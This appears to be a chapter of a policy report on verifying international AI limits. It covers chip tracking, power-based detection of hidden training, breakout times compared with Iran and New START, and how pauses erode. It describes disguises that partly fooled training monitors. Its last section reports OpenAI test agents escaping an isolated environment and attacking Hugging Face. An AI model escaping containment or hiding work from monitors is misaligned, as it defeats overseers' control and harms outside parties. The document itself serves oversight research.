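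Inspectors would have to establish whether anyone has undeclared facilities, whether the declared facilities are doing the work their operators describe, and whether the rules allow that work. This list simplifies a framework that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapted from nuclear safeguards. A violator will look for the weakest check, so even excellent monitoring of known data centres does little good if a state can build a secret one. Iraq's declared nuclear material, for example, was in order while the country worked on enriching uranium elsewhere.

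The useful evidence differs from rule to rule.

| Rule | Finding undeclared facilities | Checking declared facilities | Judging the declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Chip records, satellite images, electricity records, informants | Power and network measurements; repeating parts of the computation | Adding up operations; testing the model |
| Release rule | Unnecessary for a public release; very hard for private use of copied weights | Checking that the model on offer is the approved one | Results of safety tests |
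| Use ban | Very hard, because a few servers can be enough | Logs of prompts and outputs; staff | Reading the content and judging its purpose |
| Research ban | Very hard, because many experiments need only a handful of chips | Code, experiment logs, interviews with staff | Deciding whether a method is new and forbidden |

### Finding undeclared facilities

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced AI processors. Three firms make the fast memory these processors need, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at the factory and follow each one to a declared data centre, but chips already sold are harder to find.

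In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026) used data from Epoch AI to estimate how many chips a hidden project might have. Companies had made about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. An owner with a tenth of that million could match the 100,000-chip cluster that reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located facilities holding just 15 percent of the total, although it had looked only for large ones.

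Inspectors can also search for data centres, because these buildings use a lot of electricity and must get rid of the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten measured size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column below assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance if nobody tries to hide it | Operations possible in a year |
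|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of its size | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant and power supply | 1.3 × 10^27 |

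Satellite images usually reveal sites of about 10,000 H100s or more, but detection gets much worse below that size. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The test included very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a state hiding a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they thought the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

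Electricity records also become less useful below about the same size. Only an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, so inspectors could visit them all, although the estimate probably misses some. But millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a cluster of 100 chips. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation to get the records, while they can use satellites without anyone's cooperation.

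The lower a government sets a training ceiling, the harder violations are to find. A hidden cluster would need about 10,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations within a year, and the building housing them would be fairly conspicuous. But 100 H100s could reach 10^24, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, in nine and a half months. A search for buildings would probably never find them, so enforcing a ceiling that low depends on tracking the chips themselves.

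*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips over searching for data centres, partly because better distributed training will let several small sites do the work of one large one. Inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Later, chips might report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The method works only if the key each chip uses to sign its replies stays secret, and present chips may not be secure enough to ensure that.

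Large projects also involve many people who might talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, probably without counting those who built and maintained the data centres. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests offering informants and their families asylum, and rewarding informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission has paid out more than two billion dollars since 2010. However, tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme, and its scale still stayed secret for about 17 years. A secret AI project might need far fewer people, particularly if AI systems do much of the work.

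### Comparing a declaration with the machines

An operator's declaration would state which models its chips ran, with what code and data, and for how long. Inspectors could then do for computing what the IAEA does for plutonium, and calculate

unexplained computation = measured computation − declared computation.

As with plutonium, a small percentage error can matter when the total is large. If inspectors can measure the work of 100,000 chips only to within 5 percent, they could miss the work of 5,000 chips. Those 5,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in two months.

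Inspectors can use an external power meter to estimate how hard a chip is working, because a busy chip draws more current than an idle one. Undeclared work may show up as extra power consumption, or as a declared task that takes longer than it should. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power record allows. According to Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the limit becomes much tighter once inspectors can repeat the declared work.

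Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original. Inspectors could instead require the developer to save the weights at regular intervals, along with the data it used in between. They would pick some intervals at random, start from the saved weights, and check that the same data lead to the next saved weights. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *n* random checks will include at least one false record with probability

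1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1 percent of the records are false, for example, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false record. Inspectors must also be able to recognise it as false, and researchers are still working on tests that can detect false records designed to pass.

Rerunning a computation can also give a different result even when the operator reported the original honestly. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Baker and colleagues identified six such obstacles to repeating inference exactly, and think operators could remove all of them, for example by recording every random choice and using whole-number arithmetic. Storing the prompts and answers for inspection would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of inference, but some of the stored text would contain medical records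 or state secrets.

The inspectors would work in a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and run the machines, and the developer would control what information left the building. That information could be as little as a pass or a fail.

Inspectors could also monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would send inspectors a digital fingerprint of each message, but not the message itself. Inspectors could later choose fingerprints at random and require the operator to submit the original messages to a secure facility, where software would compare them with the declared work. The operator could see everything the device sent to inspectors, so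 neither side would have to rely on a processor that the other controlled. The device would not prevent hidden work inside the data centre, but it would make it hard to send the results out through the cables. It is still only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

### Telling training from inference

If a rule limits training but lets companies keep serving existing models, inspectors need a quick way to tell whether a chip is doing training or inference. During inference, the chip only makes predictions, but during training it also works out how to correct the model's weights and then updates them. Updating the weights mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less current with each update.

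In April 2026 Ansari noted that software had recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in data centres with cooperative users, but nobody had systematically tested it against users trying to deceive it. Three experiments have since done so. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around a chip's power cables, and Kimpson did the same.

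| Experiment | Hardware | Sample | Accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | Nine models of Nvidia chip | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 98.2 percent correct | 3.06 percent of work that was not training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | One H200 chip | 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other tasks | 97 percent correct on models new to the software | Included in the 3 percent of errors |
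| Kimpson, November | One H200 chip running one small model | 23.4 hours of recordings | Flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second stretches of forbidden training | One in 8.8 hours of declared work |

The first two teams found that how well software detected disguised training depended heavily on whether it had learned from examples of the same disguise. Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 families of disguise and tested each on software that had learned only from the others. The software was right about 92 percent of the time on average, but only 43 percent of the time on the hardest family. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises in the same way. Their software caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time and the fourth in 48 to 88 percent of recordings. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in current raised the last figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training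 by 28 to 69 percent.

Kimpson instead taught the monitor only what permitted work looks like, so that anything else would set off an alarm. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. This approach needs no examples of disguises, but it needs a recording that includes every kind of permitted work and nothing forbidden. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of the recording, the alarm went off almost constantly during that activity, so inspectors would have known that something was wrong. When the recording contained forbidden training, the monitor could miss hidden training with no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and test the monitor by running training of their own.

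The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was running inference for only about half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, but the test was so short that the true rate could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every thousand hours would mean 100 an hour at a site with 100,000 chips.

The software may also work less well outside the laboratory that developed it. When Kimpson tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software on new recordings from the same type of chip, one version classified every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other rarely made this mistake but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

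The experiments involved at most eight chips at a time, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the approach to a whole data centre, but only with simulated power readings. Rahman and Tajdari's method also requires readings that the operator cannot alter, which would need new hardware protections. External sensors avoid this problem, but inspectors would have to install and guard very large numbers of them.

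### A legal boundary that is weakening

Being able to tell training from inference allows a treaty such as the MIRI draft to stop new models from being trained without switching off existing ones. If inspectors couldn't tell them apart, governments would have to either shut down the data centres or trust their operators.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting fast connections between chips so that they can run AI models but cannot efficiently train a large one together. In a large training run, groups of chips must repeatedly combine their corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 400 billion weights, a full set of corrections takes 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a page of text takes a few kilobytes. If inspectors allowed fast connections only within groups of 128 chips, each group could therefore still answer customers'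 questions, but combining corrections across groups would be too slow for efficient training. The limit would become less effective as developers found ways to train with less communication.

The boundary between training and inference was clearest when developers did nearly all their training in one long run and then served the finished model. Reinforcement learning mixes the two, because the model's attempts at problems are inference and only the updates that follow are training. Companies also use one model to write training examples for another. The EU counts that computation towards the new model's training total, but a current sensor would correctly identify it as inference.

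A law could define training as any change to a model's weights, which sensors might be able to detect. But this definition would cover a hospital that adapts a small model to its own records, and leave out longer inference and other work that makes frontier models more capable. A broader definition would fit the danger better, but inspectors would have to find out what a model's outputs were for, which they couldn't do with a power meter.

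### Judging whether the work is allowed

An accurate declaration may still describe a training run that violates the rules. Under a compute ceiling, inspectors can calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of data, then confirm those two figures by repeating samples of the training run. A limit on capabilities requires inspectors to test the model, and few developers would give their weights to a rival's inspectors.

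Confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips, might let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. Both sides would approve a testing program in advance, and the chip would run it on the encrypted weights and reveal only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute tried a version of this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But a treaty would need chips that could resist tampering by a government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing features.

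To enforce a release rule, inspectors would have to confirm that customers get the model the regulator approved. A chip could help by signing a record of which weights produced each answer. To enforce a use ban, inspectors would have to read prompts and outputs, and often guess the user's purpose.

### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues grouped the main methods of checking compliance into six layers. Once fully developed, each layer could work largely on its own, so if a violator defeated one, another might still catch them.

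| Layer | Evidence | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip used | Limited versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Needs development; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and repeated computation | Power use and other measurements; samples of declared work | Needs development, mass-produced sensors and secure computing centres |
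| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Admissions and inconsistent answers | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Exists already, but other countries may not trust the findings |

The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work, because a government can vet and watch the staff of a secret project. The technical layers provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's courage, but violators could probably get around them until researchers solve many remaining problems.

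Ansari rated 20 hardware methods by readiness and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least mature. One example is a counter built into each chip that reliably records how many operations it has performed. Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started at the end of 2026, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Replacing four million H100s sooner, at 30,000 dollars each, would cost 120 billion dollars.

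Physical access can make up for much of the missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre at any time can count the chips, watch them through cameras and question the staff. If doubts remain, they can have the operator turn the chips off. It is much easier to confirm that chips have no power than to work out what they are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the last resort that makes it workable to monitor known sites. But governments may refuse to give inspectors this much access, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman describe.

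### Research bans and privacy

A ban on research is harder to check than a limit on training, because much of the research needs few chips. Scher cites a study that found developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the technical advances that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight.

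Ideas that work in a small experiment often fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. Under a treaty, inspectors would already be monitoring most clusters of that size and could check the code for undeclared methods. Most people and companies would also obey a criminal law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

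Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on AI research. Eight concern secret projects, including search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable. Twelve apply to declared organisations such as today's AI companies. These organisations might have to register research plans in advance, submit results before publication and accept full-time inspectors, like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at power plants since 1978. Five apply to the use of known chips, and three would keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

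Inspectors can't tell whether research is legal just by detecting a training run. A run that adapts an existing model for a hospital might use the same amount of power as one that tests a forbidden method. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to read the code, and perhaps notes and conversations as well. An AI system could read the code and report only suspected violations, but somebody would have to check that it read all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

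The ban would also have to cover research by AI models. Scher's list includes software that would screen all prompts and outputs on monitored systems for forbidden research, which would affect every user. Other measures would put monitoring software on researchers' work computers, or have researchers work in secure rooms without their phones. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Software that reported only suspected violations would be less intrusive, but users would have to trust whoever controlled it and decided what it searched for.

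Inspectors can partly check a training limit by measuring power and counting chips, without reading what people write. No similar method exists for a research ban, so checking one is likely to intrude much more on people's privacy.

### Public releases, private use and copied weights

A public release is easy to see, and a regulator can test the model as an ordinary customer would. But Baker and colleagues point out that tests of public products would not detect a model that an organisation uses privately, for example to run a disinformation campaign, carry out cyberattacks or do unsafe research. A dishonest company might also recognise the regulator's questions and handle them differently.

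Copied weights are very difficult to find, because a copy can run on a few servers. The work would probably fall within the sensors' margin of error, and so few people might be involved that none of them would talk. Baker and colleagues think only chip security features and network taps might detect it, and only on chips that have them. They designed their six layers of verification for thousands of chips working for months, rather than for a few servers.

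*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests preventing copies of a model's weights by keeping them inside a heavily secured data centre and monitoring everything that happens there. This could work only if the developer has not already published the weights and nobody has stolen them, and inspectors may be unable to tell whether a theft has happened.

The simplest rule to verify would be a cap on the number of chips that a company or country may own. Inspectors would need to find undeclared clusters but not to know what the chips were used for, so developers could keep their code, data and weights secret. However, the cap would restrict medical research and weather forecasting on those chips as much as the training of a dangerous model.

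## How fast a violator could break out

A rule holds only if a violator's breakout time, *B*, is longer than the time others need to notice the violation, *D*, plus the time they need to respond effectively, *R*. Better inspection reduces *D* and advance planning can reduce *R*, but neither lengthens *B*.

### Iran and the one-year target

Negotiators have used breakout time most explicitly with Iran. They defined it as the time Iran would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, usually by the IAEA's 25-kilogram measure. It depends on how much enrichment remains to be done and how fast Iran's centrifuges can do it:

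breakout time ≈ enrichment work remaining ÷ work the centrifuges do in a year.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 units. Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers limited it to enriching with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges. At roughly 0.9 units each, they could do about 4,550 units a year, so enriching enough for a bomb would have taken 14 months. Iran could also keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent. Starting with that would have saved almost 1,000 units and cut the time to just under a year.

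A stock of more highly enriched uranium makes breakout much faster, because most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning. Only seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Enriching it to 60 percent removes all but about five of the other 993, and reaching the 90 percent used in weapons requires removing about four more. Enriching one bomb's worth from 60 percent takes only about 60 units, which the same 5,060 centrifuges could do in five days.

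Official and expert estimates followed the same pattern, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

| Date | Time to make one bomb's worth of uranium | Iran's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2 to 3 months | Over 10,000 centrifuges running; some uranium at 20 percent |
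| 2016 to early 2019 | At least 12 months | Keeping to the 2015 agreement |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | More centrifuges and over three times the permitted stock |
| March 2022 | As little as a week | Better centrifuges; some uranium at 60 percent |
| May 2025 | Probably less than a week | A larger stock at 60 percent |

Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the issue in the Obama White House, later wrote that the one-year goal was meant to leave time for an international response. But Iran never had to make a sudden dash. After President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, Iran began in 2019 to exceed its limits one at a time, telling the IAEA in advance, so *D* was close to zero. Iran's breakout time still fell from a year to about a week in three years, because renewed American sanctions did not make Iran stop and no single step looked like the start of building a bomb.

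By 2025 the margin had gone. Iran could have made its first bomb's worth between two of the IAEA's monthly checks.

The measure has limits. It does not show whether a government wants a bomb, and American intelligence agencies still judged in 2025 that Iran was not building one. It covers producing the material but not turning it into a weapon. It also assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, although American agencies long thought it more likely to use secret ones, an approach that the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* calls "sneak-out". A country would gain little from a single untested bomb, and making several would take longer and give others more time to notice.

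### What the strikes on Iran achieved

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Estimates of the delay caused by the June strikes varied widely. The Pentagon said one to two years and Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. American intelligence agencies estimated a shorter delay. Before the strikes they thought Iran could make the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards in about nine months to a year. That estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two months of the second war, according to a Reuters report summarised by Middle East Eye.

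The strikes therefore seem to have added roughly half a year to *B*, but they made *D* much longer. Iran has not allowed inspectors into the bombed sites since. The IAEA cannot verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the strikes, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. In mid-November 2026 an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war ended permanently. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* notes that there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move towards a bomb, but inspectors are no longer in a position to find any.

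### New START's reserves

Iran would still have to make its bomb material, but the United States and Russia already have finished warheads in storage. New START's cap of 1,550 warheads did not cover these reserves. The treaty did limit launchers and bombers to 800, including those not in service, so that neither side could keep a large spare force ready to load with stored warheads.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how quickly the United States could add warheads.

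| American force | Possible addition | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 bombs and cruise missiles | Days or weeks for the hundreds stored at bomber bases |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 warheads, more in theory | Many months, as each submarine returns to port |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads | Longer, with several years to refill 50 empty silos |

If the United States loaded every warhead it could, its total would rise to about 3,500, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Life after New START* (2026). Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds of weapons to its bombers.

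Both governments could accept such a short breakout time because breaking out would not have won a war. Each had enough warheads on submarines at sea to retaliate after any attack, so neither needed months to prepare a response. A short *B* is much more dangerous if the violator gains an advantage that its rival can no longer counter.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had stopped exchanging data under it in 2023, though American officials thought it had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at most. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, without inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, wanted to accept because she thought Russia could load stored warheads "very rapidly" and pull ahead (Breaking Defense, 2026). Trump rejected an extension and called for a better treaty. The day before the treaty expired,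 Russia's foreign ministry said that neither side was bound any longer (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*). In the following days, an American official said the United States had warheads in reserve and could field them if the president ordered it (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The two countries also reportedly agreed to keep talking.

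### How long a forbidden training run would take

For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of enrichment is the training run. The formula for training compute, rearranged, gives its length as

*t* = *C* ÷ (*n* × *s* × *u*),

where *C* is the training compute, *n* the number of chips, *s* a chip's full speed in operations per second, and *u* the share of that speed it achieves in practice. A chip like the H100 has an *s* of about 10^15, and 40 percent is a reasonable value for *u*.

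| Chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The real time is longer than the table shows because the formula leaves out several sources of delay. A developer must collect and clean the data, and find people who know how to run a very large cluster. Some runs fail because chips break or the training becomes unstable. After pre-training, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning can take weeks or months more.

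However, a violator could do much of this work before breaking any rule. Unless the rules also restrict research, it can lawfully gather data, hire staff and practise on small models. *B* is measured from the first forbidden step, so for a well-prepared violator it may be close to the computing time alone.

Better algorithms shorten the breakout time further. If their efficiency triples each year, then after two years 100,000 chips could complete in a little over three days a training run that takes them 29 days today. A violator could also save time by continuing to train a model it already has.

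### Four regimes compared

The table below assumes a violator that wants a model needing 10^26 operations.

| Rule | What the violator already has | Approximate breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | The trained weights | Minutes to hours |
| Ban on training, chips unmonitored | 100,000 chips in service | About a month, plus later training |
| Ban on training, chips monitored | The same chips, with inspectors present | About the same, but others notice much sooner |
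| Limit on chip production | Too few chips | Months to years |

A violator could break a release ban by uploading a model's weights. A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can upload in 11 minutes, too quickly for anyone to respond. Only a model kept on its developer's servers, as Fable 5 was, can be withdrawn after release. A release ban therefore depends on deterring violators in advance, which may work on a company with assets to lose but not on a thief or a hostile state.

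If a rule banned training but left chips unmonitored, a government could break it by loading different software. The data centre would look the same from outside. Other countries would have about a month to learn of the change, agree on what had happened and act, and they might not find out until the new model was finished.

**Training ban with monitored chips.** Monitoring helps by reducing *D*, since it doesn't slow the chips down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how inspectors can account for chip-hours, confirming what each data centre has been doing until the unexplained hours are too few for a violation. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, and 100,000 chips provide 877 million a year. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of those, the remaining 44 million are not enough for the run. But a run of 10^24 operations,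 the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, takes only 0.7 million. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of the year's chip-hours.

A government might also throw the inspectors out and train openly. Everyone would know at once, but if it had 100,000 chips in one place, other countries would have only about a month to respond. A low ceiling on training compute still helps, even though a cluster that large can pass it in seven hours, because a dangerous model may need far more compute. If danger begins at 10^26 operations, nearly all of the month remains when the violator crosses a ceiling of 10^24. That gap gives other countries time to respond, as does the gap between uranium enriched to 3.67 percent and bomb material, but better algorithms shrink the gap for AI.

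**Limits on chip production.** A violator without enough chips must make, buy or steal them and then house them. The fastest completed data centre for frontier AI took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one using a gigawatt of power will take 12, according to figures that Finke (2026) cites in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A violator that also needed its own factory for advanced chips would probably need several years. But a production limit causes these delays only for violators that don't already have enough chips. Companies have made about 20 million, so a limit adopted now would do little to slow the countries that own most of them unless it also controlled existing chips.

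### What accumulates during a pause

A pause in training may not stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. Critics worry that when the pause ends, or someone breaks it, developers will use all the accumulated chips and methods at once and jump ahead too suddenly to test the intermediate models. Suppose the number of chips doubles every six months and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After two years there are 16 times as many chips, and each can do what nine do today. A month-long training run could then achieve what would take 144 times the compute of a month-long run today.

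*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what this does to an agreement between two countries. One leads by six months, and the other would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, and has less left to learn as the gap closes. Both countries pause, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower starts cheating after one year, it catches up in 8.6 months. If it starts after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later.

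The model then asks when cheating pays. The chance of catching a violator in time is

1 − e^(−*mw*),

where *m* is the average number of detections per month that the monitoring would produce and *w* is the number of months available. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance is enough to deter cheating, because a country that is caught loses the benefits of the agreement and ends up in a race. As *w* shrinks, *m* must rise to keep the chance at 32 percent, and monitoring costs more. Once *w* falls below 6.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. That happens after 18.9 months.

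| Change to the example | How long both sides still gain from the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not even at the start |

The dates should not be taken as forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values the model gives to survival and strategic control. The model also treats being overtaken temporarily as a decisive loss, although in its own numbers the original leader would still reach the most advanced AI first. Deterrence at 32 percent is also weak protection, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. The direction of the result is more convincing than the dates. If chips keep accumulating, an agreement needs faster detection each year to stay equally safe. This is a problem for Plan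 A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for an American and Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040.

One reply to the worry about accumulation is to restrict chips and research as well as training, as the MIRI draft does with research. A pause might also slow chip production by itself, since companies would have less reason to buy chips for training, though demand for inference could keep production up.

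Another reply, which Finke suggests, is to end the pause gradually by raising the ceiling in steps as conditions are met. A fixed end date is simpler, but developers who expected the limit to lapse would spend the pause preparing for its end. Steps would let people test each generation of models before moving to the next, although they would not help if a country broke out early.

The jump would also mostly bring developers back to where they would have been without a pause. They would get there later, with more safety research done, but the faster jump would leave them with less experience of the models in between. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 27 percent. That figure depends on the assumption that safety research during the pause makes later models much less dangerous. If it doesn't, the critics have the stronger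 argument, because a pause would make the jump larger without making it safer.

### Which responses could arrive in time

Economic sanctions are the usual response to a broken treaty, but they work slowly. The UN first imposed them over Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and the agreement capping the programme came in 2015. The threat of sanctions might deter a country from training a forbidden model, and sanctions could punish it afterwards, but they could not stop a training run that took only a month.

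In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating resumes its own development, which it can do quickly if its chips and staff are still in place. The threat to resume is credible only if racing is better for that country than waiting while its rival pulls ahead. Resuming would also bring back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries comply and 40 percent if both race.

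A formal withdrawal gives others some warning. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, based on how fast an outsider could build a data centre. A longer period would give the remaining members more time to react, but it would hold back a member that needed to keep ahead of a country outside the agreement. The 29-day run would fit within the four months, so the notice protects the others only if they can check that the departing country hasn't started early.

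In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a faster and more dangerous response. They argued that if one state tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, and that the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from trying. Spies or hackers might first covertly corrupt a training run. If that failed, a rival could attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it. Hendrycks and his co-authors called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the leading powers. They wanted governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities.

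Sabotage could work within a month, which is too short for sanctions. But an attacker must know which data centre to hit and be confident that the training run there is the dangerous one. If the attacker waits too long, the developer will have copies of the weights elsewhere, and destroying the building will not destroy the model. AI progress is also gradual, so governments could disagree about when a project had gone too far, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can see. A mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent.

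The threat would also give governments a reason to hide their projects, spread them over many sites or put them underground, which would lengthen *D*. Iran is a discouraging precedent. Its attackers were much stronger, knew where the main plants were and bombed them heavily, yet by the American agencies' estimate they delayed the program by only about half a year, and they lost track of the uranium. Sabotage may work better against a training run, which needs thousands of delicate machines to work together for weeks, but it would have to be repeated each time the project recovered.

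Scher and colleagues would keep sabotage as a last resort within their treaty, after sanctions and other pressure. Inspectors would already know where the chips were, so an attacker would be less likely to hit the wrong site. Finke also describes proposals for hardware that would let each member halt the others' chips by withholding a digital key. This would bring *R* down to hours without an attack. Nobody has built such a system for a treaty, and a country that accepted it would let its rivals switch off its hospitals' and companies' AI in any other dispute.

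## Harm that occurs before a model is released

A company can cause harm with an AI model it has never released, even if it breaks no rules and doesn't intend any harm. AI agents are copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. The model behind most of the attack was not available to customers.

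An unreleased model could also do harm if someone stole its weights or an employee misused it. It might give its owner too much power, or pass hidden faults on to the models it helps build.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's technical report describes the main model as an internal research prototype that was "not intended for release". The company was running a routine safety evaluation of how well this model and a commercial one, GPT-5.6 Sol, could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. OpenAI runs such tests before a release to decide what protections the public version needs.

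The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. At OpenAI's request, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed the records and found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of them had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

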